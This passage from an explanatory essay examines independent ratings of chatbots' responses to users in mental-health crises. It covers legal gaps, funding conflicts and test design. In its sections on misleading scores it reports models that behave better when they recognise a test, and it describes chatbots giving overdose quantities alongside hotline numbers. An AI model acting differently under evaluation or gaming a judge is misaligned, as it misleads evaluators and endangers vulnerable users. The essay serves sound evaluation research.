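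Lawsuits may also discourage labs from testing themselves. National Law Review expects plaintiffs to demand internal safety evaluations and records of attempts to make the model fail. A cautious lawyer might prefer that the company not run an evaluation whose results could reach a jury. SB 1119 makes testing harder to avoid by requiring a risk assessment, but only for children. An outside rater can test for dangers that the lab would rather not document.

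Gaps in the law are the strongest reason to think ratings would add something. SB 243 deals with suicide and self-harm, and SB 1119 with minors. Neither mentions delusions, although SB 1119 bans excessive flattery of children. If a chatbot confirms an adult's belief that he has a secret mission, his main legal protection is the chance to sue after the harm is done. Ratings that cover delusions and mania could influence a lab before the harm occurs.

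The argument for ratings is still mostly about what they could do. None of the court rulings described here relied on one, and legislators responded to Adam Raine's death without waiting for a comparative score. A partial test of whether ratings are needed will be possible after July 2027, when SB 243's first reports are due and SB 1119's main duties take effect. If chatbots then improve for children in crisis but not for deluded adults, the law will have driven the change, and there will be a stronger case for rating what it doesn't cover. Ratings will look much less necessary if unrated labs improve equally for both groups.

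## How a chatbot could score well without protecting users

If ratings are to cover what the law leaves out, such as adults with delusions, a better score has to mean better replies to real people. A lab could raise its score in several ways without improving those replies. Some of them have already happened with AI, but nobody has shown that a lab used any of them to improve a crisis rating.

| How a score could mislead | Status |
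|---|---|
| The lab trains on public test cases | Observed in AI, on school maths; conjectured for crisis tests |
| The lab enters its most favourable version | Observed in AI, on a general leaderboard; conjectured for crisis tests |
| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | Observed in AI; effect on crisis tests unknown |
| The chatbot adds a hotline to replies that need something else | Observed in AI, but not as a response to ratings |
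| The chatbot improves mainly on explicit disclosures | Observed in AI; cause unclear |
| The company turns away people at risk to raise its score | Observed only in other industries |
| Those people move to a worse, unrated product | Conjectured |

### Preparing for the test

Anyone can download VERA-MH, including the labs whose chatbots it tests. It generates new conversations each time, so a model can't simply memorise the answers. But the 100 personas stay the same, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a lab could tune its model to them. The lab could run thousands of practice conversations with those personas, score the replies with the same automated judge, and train the model to produce the replies that score highest. Some of that training would help real users, but some would only teach the model to exploit quirks of the judge.

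A lab could also train on a test by accident. Transluce has released its transcripts, personas, scoring criteria and more than a million judging results, and material on the web often ends up in training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular public benchmark. Several model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the leading models showed little difference.

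A lab can raise its score without any further training by choosing which version of its chatbot to enter. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Meta's high published ranking came from an experimental variant tuned for conversation, and the model people could download ranked far lower.

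The same trick would work on a crisis test. Suppose a lab has ten versions of a chatbot that all fail in 20% of conversations, and runs VERA-MH's recommended 200 conversations on each. By luck alone, the best of the ten will typically show a failure rate of about 16%. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one provider at around $220, so testing all ten versions would cost about $2,200. The lab could also test one version ten times and publish the best result. Belli and colleagues warn that labs could cherry-pick results this way unless an independent body checks how they ran the test.

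Models can also behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Since 2025, labs and outside evaluators have reported that some models' written reasoning has mentioned that a conversation looks like a test, and in some experiments this changed how the models behaved. The effect on crisis tests is unclear. Clinicians found most of SIM-VAIL's simulated exchanges plausible, but a model might detect patterns that a clinician would miss, especially if the same 100 characters are reused. This is probably less of a problem for DelusionEval because its messages come from real people.

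### Adding a hotline to every reply

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found many replies that mentioned help but offered little. GPT-4o mini often told people in crisis that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, then suggested a mental health professional. The automated judge typically gave such replies 3 out of 5. About 27% of GPT-4o mini's replies on suicidal thoughts fell in the middle band of scores. The newer GPT-5 nano did better, often giving helplines by region and simple ways to calm down.

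A chatbot can also give a hotline number alongside a dangerous answer. When a user asked about fatal overdoses, Llama 4 Scout listed quantities for several common medicines and ended with the number of a US poison helpline. The reply still got the lowest possible score. Grok 4 Fast also tended to open with a brief caution and then give detailed instructions.

The hotline number a chatbot gives may also be useless to the user. The researchers ran their tests outside the United States, but the models commonly gave American contacts. A test that gives credit for any hotline would miss this, so a rater should check that the service exists, is open and serves the user's country.

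There is much less evidence on how users react to formulaic replies. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that boilerplate may make people feel dismissed and discourage them from seeking help again. That is plausible, but they scored replies to messages from existing datasets and did not ask anyone how the replies felt. Even a stock paragraph might be useful to someone who has never heard of a crisis line. Researchers could show several versions of the same referral to people who have been through a crisis and ask which they would have acted on.

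### Improving only on the obvious cases

A lab could also score well by handling people who say plainly that they want to die and neglecting everyone else. Test results so far fit this pattern. Mpathic, a company in Seattle, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and tested six major models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the models generally handled explicit risk better than subtle signs. They did worse on eating disorders, where a user may describe the problem as dieting, discipline or fitness. Their advice also tended to get worse in long conversations.

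Models still help with farewell notes, perhaps also because the signs of distress are subtle. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models "aren't great at detecting" this distress.

A chatbot could pass a test of whether it recognises risk and still give a suicidal person the information they asked for. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models could label an indirect message as a sign of crisis but still answer it as an ordinary question.

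None of this shows that labs trained for the tests. People also find subtle signs harder to recognise, so models would probably do worse on them even if nobody had published a score. A rater could separate the two explanations by writing new conversations, as subtle as those in the public test but involving different people and problems, much as IIHS did when it crashed cars on the passenger side. If a chatbot did well on the public conversations and badly on the new ones, training for the test would be the more likely explanation.

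### Turning away people at risk

New York's heart surgeons may have improved their ratings by declining the sickest patients. The nearest equivalent in AI is Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors, but the company acted after lawsuits and official inquiries, not to improve a rating.

A chatbot can turn people away in less obvious ways, such as refusing to discuss suicide, ending the conversation, or cutting the user off at a usage limit. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that signs of a crisis should override paywalls and session limits. A test through the API would not show whether the app lifts them in a crisis.

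When a chatbot turns away suicidal users, the harm depends on where they go next. In Liao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 behaved harmfully five or more times in 16.7% of conversations, compared with 76.7% for Replika. If a chatbot like GPT-5.5 turned away 100 suicidal users, it would avoid about 17 such conversations and could report a perfect record. But if 22 of those users went to an app like Replika, they would have about 17 such conversations there. If more than 22 went, there would be more of them than before. Any users whom the first chatbot would have helped would also lose that help.

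Nobody knows how many users would move to other apps if a chatbot abandoned them. A rater can reduce a lab's temptation to abandon users by counting each case as a failure, and by testing companion apps as well as the large general chatbots. It can't do much about apps that are too small or too new for it to know about.

### Who writes and pays for the tests

Most current tests have some connection to the companies they evaluate. Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the funders of its Youth AI Safety Institute, alongside philanthropic donors. The institute says it alone controls its standards and results. Companies can comment on the facts before publication but can't approve or edit the findings.

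Its ratings don't track its funding in any simple way. ChatGPT got the worst possible grade five months after the institute named the OpenAI Foundation as a funder. Claude has the best grade of the large chatbots, but Common Sense Media published that grade two months before that announcement. Funding could still have subtler effects, such as influencing which products the institute tests first or how soon it retests them.

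OpenAI wrote MentalHealthBench, but the benchmark is open, so outsiders can at least rerun it. OpenAI's earlier figures were harder to check. In 2025 it announced that it had cut replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. That may well be a large improvement, but OpenAI both defined the behaviour and measured it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised this arrangement in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

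Spring Health, which proposed VERA-MH as a new industry standard, does not make a large general chatbot, so it has little reason to favour one lab over another. But it sells access to mental health care, and one of VERA-MH's five measures is whether a chatbot guides people to human care. That measure makes clinical sense, but it also suits the company's business. Spring Health invited public comments for 60 days before finalising the test.

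Mpathic has a more direct conflict of interest. Labs pay it to improve how their models handle high-risk conversations, and its benchmark ranks leading labs' models. The company could be tempted to rate a customer's model too favorably, or to publish alarming results to attract new customers. Nothing in the published results suggests that it did either, but readers can't judge the risk without knowing which labs were customers at the time.

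The cost of running tests is too low to explain this dependence on labs. Testing 20 chatbots with VERA-MH every month, at $220 per test, would cost about $53,000 a year. Clinicians, new scenarios and manual testers cost far more, but a foundation or a group of insurers could plausibly pay for them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to provide funding and accreditation, so that developers would no longer choose their own assessors. This would weaken the link between a lab's money and its grade, but it would also give one body a lot of power over who can be a rater. Someone would also have to decide which tests deserve accreditation while clinicians still disagree about what makes a good reply. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly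 designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

### Transluce's contract and the AEF-1 standard

Transluce depended on labs for permission to study their consumer apps and for data on real conversations. It published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with a disclosure that follows the AEF-1 standard.

A contract can determine what an evaluator sees and what it may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that these contracts cover access, security, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. If the access rights are vague, a lab can restrict them once the evaluator finds something worrying. Outsiders usually can't check the terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects whose contract terms were not public, so it had to judge independence from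 other signs. Transluce's template is therefore an improvement, although it may not show every change that a particular lab negotiated.

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions and a checklist. Evaluators use it to disclose the conditions they worked under, including their access and independence. The company that makes the system must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. On the checklist, evaluators state whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the company or its direct competitors. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it helped set the standard it reports against.

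In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard has serious gaps. Its question about staff covers only people who work for the evaluator and the company under evaluation at the same time, so it misses someone who left the company last month or hopes to work there. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, though the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's stake.

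One of his examples concerns Transluce's mental health report. A co-author had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, a model the report evaluated. There is no sign that this helped OpenAI, since GPT-4o was among the worst-performing models. The broad requirement to disclose relevant conflicts might cover past consulting, even though the checklist has no question about it. A specific question would be better because evaluators wouldn't have to decide what is relevant. The Youth AI Safety Institute has the same gap in its rule for advisers, which excludes current employees of funders and partners but not former ones.

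Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 can't stop an evaluator from softening its findings to keep its access. This is probably the hardest conflict of interest to remove. Transluce is better protected than many evaluators because it ran most of its test on models that anyone can reach through an API. If a lab stopped giving it access, Transluce would lose the comparison with the consumer app and the data on real conversations, but it could still publish a rating.

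The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. They must have full editorial control, no other significant commercial business with the companies, and no payment that depends on their findings. If a chatbot rater had to meet the same conditions, mpathic would probably fail because of its consulting. The Youth AI Safety Institute would be harder to judge, since a grant is not obviously commercial business.

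### Open tests and secret tests

Outsiders can check an open test for biased scenarios, rerun it, and find mistakes in the judge's scores. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, partly so that others can replicate their work. But a lab can train for whatever the rater publishes. The British government's AI Security Institute notes that the proposal also allows "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold sensitive details to prevent misuse or to keep test material out of training data.

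The US standards agency, NIST, has a programme that tests models on blind datasets, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported. But when tests are secret, everyone has to trust the rater. If a company with a bad grade claims that the scenarios were unfair, nobody outside can tell whether it is right.

A rater can run both a public set of conversations and a secret set of similar difficulty. The public set shows labs and critics what the test is like, and the gap between the two results shows how much a lab has fitted its chatbot to the public set. If a chatbot failed 5% of 200 public conversations and 15% of 200 secret ones, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that gap. A gap between 5% and 8% could easily be luck, so this check would catch only fairly blatant training for the test.

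The secret set of test conversations has to change, because a lab can see them as soon as the rater uses them. Every message to ChatGPT or Claude passes through the company's servers. A lab might promise not to search its logs for them, but the promise would be hard to check. If a model can be downloaded by anyone, the rater can avoid this problem by running it on its own computers.

If a rater uses new scenarios each round and a chatbot's failure rate rises from 20% to 26%, the chatbot may have got worse, or the new scenarios may be harder. Schools have the same problem with exams, and a common solution is to repeat some questions. A rater could reuse a quarter of its secret scenarios to adjust for difficulty, but labs may have already seen them.

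The rater can also prove that it didn't change the scenarios to suit a particular result. Before testing, it would publish a digital fingerprint of the whole set, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. After retiring the scenarios, it would release them so anyone could check them against the code. This wouldn't show that the rater chose fair scenarios, but critics could then examine them and argue about the next set.

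### Testing the real product, repeatedly

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends accessing a system the way its users do and reproducing real conditions. For chatbots, this means testing the public app through ordinary accounts. This makes it harder for companies to supply a special version for testing, much as buying cars from dealers does for carmakers. It also covers banners, memory and usage limits, which an API test leaves out.

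Consumer testing is slow, though, and the company may later dispute what state an account was in, as OpenAI did over parental alerts. A thousand invented crises could also delay OpenAI's human reviewers in responding to a real one. The rater could give its list of test accounts only to the review team, but would have to trust the team not to share it with the engineers. Using cheap API tests for most measurements and fewer consumer tests as a check would limit these problems.

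A grade should carry the date and the version tested, and should expire. Frequent retesting can also mislead, because scores vary by chance. If a chatbot's underlying failure rate stayed at 20% and a rater ran 200 conversations each month, its monthly results would typically range from about 15% to 25% over a year. Newspapers could report several improvements and declines in a product that had not changed. Averaging the last few rounds would make the grade steadier but slower to reflect a real improvement.

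Companies should get a retest after they fix a problem. But a company that can take unlimited retests and keep only its best score can repeat what Meta did on Chatbot Arena. The rater should set the number of retests in advance and publish every result.

### Making needless referrals count

A chatbot that recommends a hotline to everyone would get full marks on a test that only rewards referrals. VERA-MH includes ten no-risk personas, but when the judge finds no risk in a conversation, it marks the conversation as not relevant and stops. A needless referral there therefore doesn't appear to lower the chatbot's score.

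One remedy is to subtract points for needless referrals:

score = R − w × N

R is the percentage of people needing a referral who get one, N is the percentage of people not needing one who get one anyway, and w is how bad a needless referral is compared with a missed one. If w is 0.5, a chatbot that refers everyone scores 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50. A chatbot that refers 90% of those who need it and 5% of those who don't scores 90 − 0.5 × 5 = 87.5. Without the penalty, the first chatbot would score higher, 100 to 90.

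Choosing the weight w is as much a moral judgement as a technical one. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tolerance for false alarms suggests a small w. If w is too large, a lab may make its chatbot hesitate in unclear cases, where hesitation is most dangerous. The rater could apply the penalty only in cases where clinicians all agree that nobody needs a referral, such as a question about ADHD or a novelist's question about a character. The chatbot would then lose no points for being careful in ambiguous conversations.

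### Using labs' own data

Labs can see things that no outside test can reveal. Transluce has published a privacy-preserving dataset of how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Real conversations could also help detect whether a chatbot recognises when it is being tested. Under outside supervision, a lab could run the rater's judge on a sample of real conversations and compare the results with those from simulated users of the same kind. If the chatbot behaved much better with simulated users, the test would be either too easy to pass or too recognisable.

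The main drawback of sharing conversations with raters is the risk to privacy. People in crisis tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing their names may not be enough to hide who they are. The lab also decides which conversations to share, so it might leave out the most embarrassing ones or those its own classifier missed, which are the ones a rater would most like to see.

Reports of serious incidents would be even more useful, but they shouldn't lower a lab's grade directly, or the lab would have a reason to stop looking for incidents. The rater could instead turn each incident into new test scenarios for every chatbot, much as IIHS used fatal crashes to design its small overlap test.
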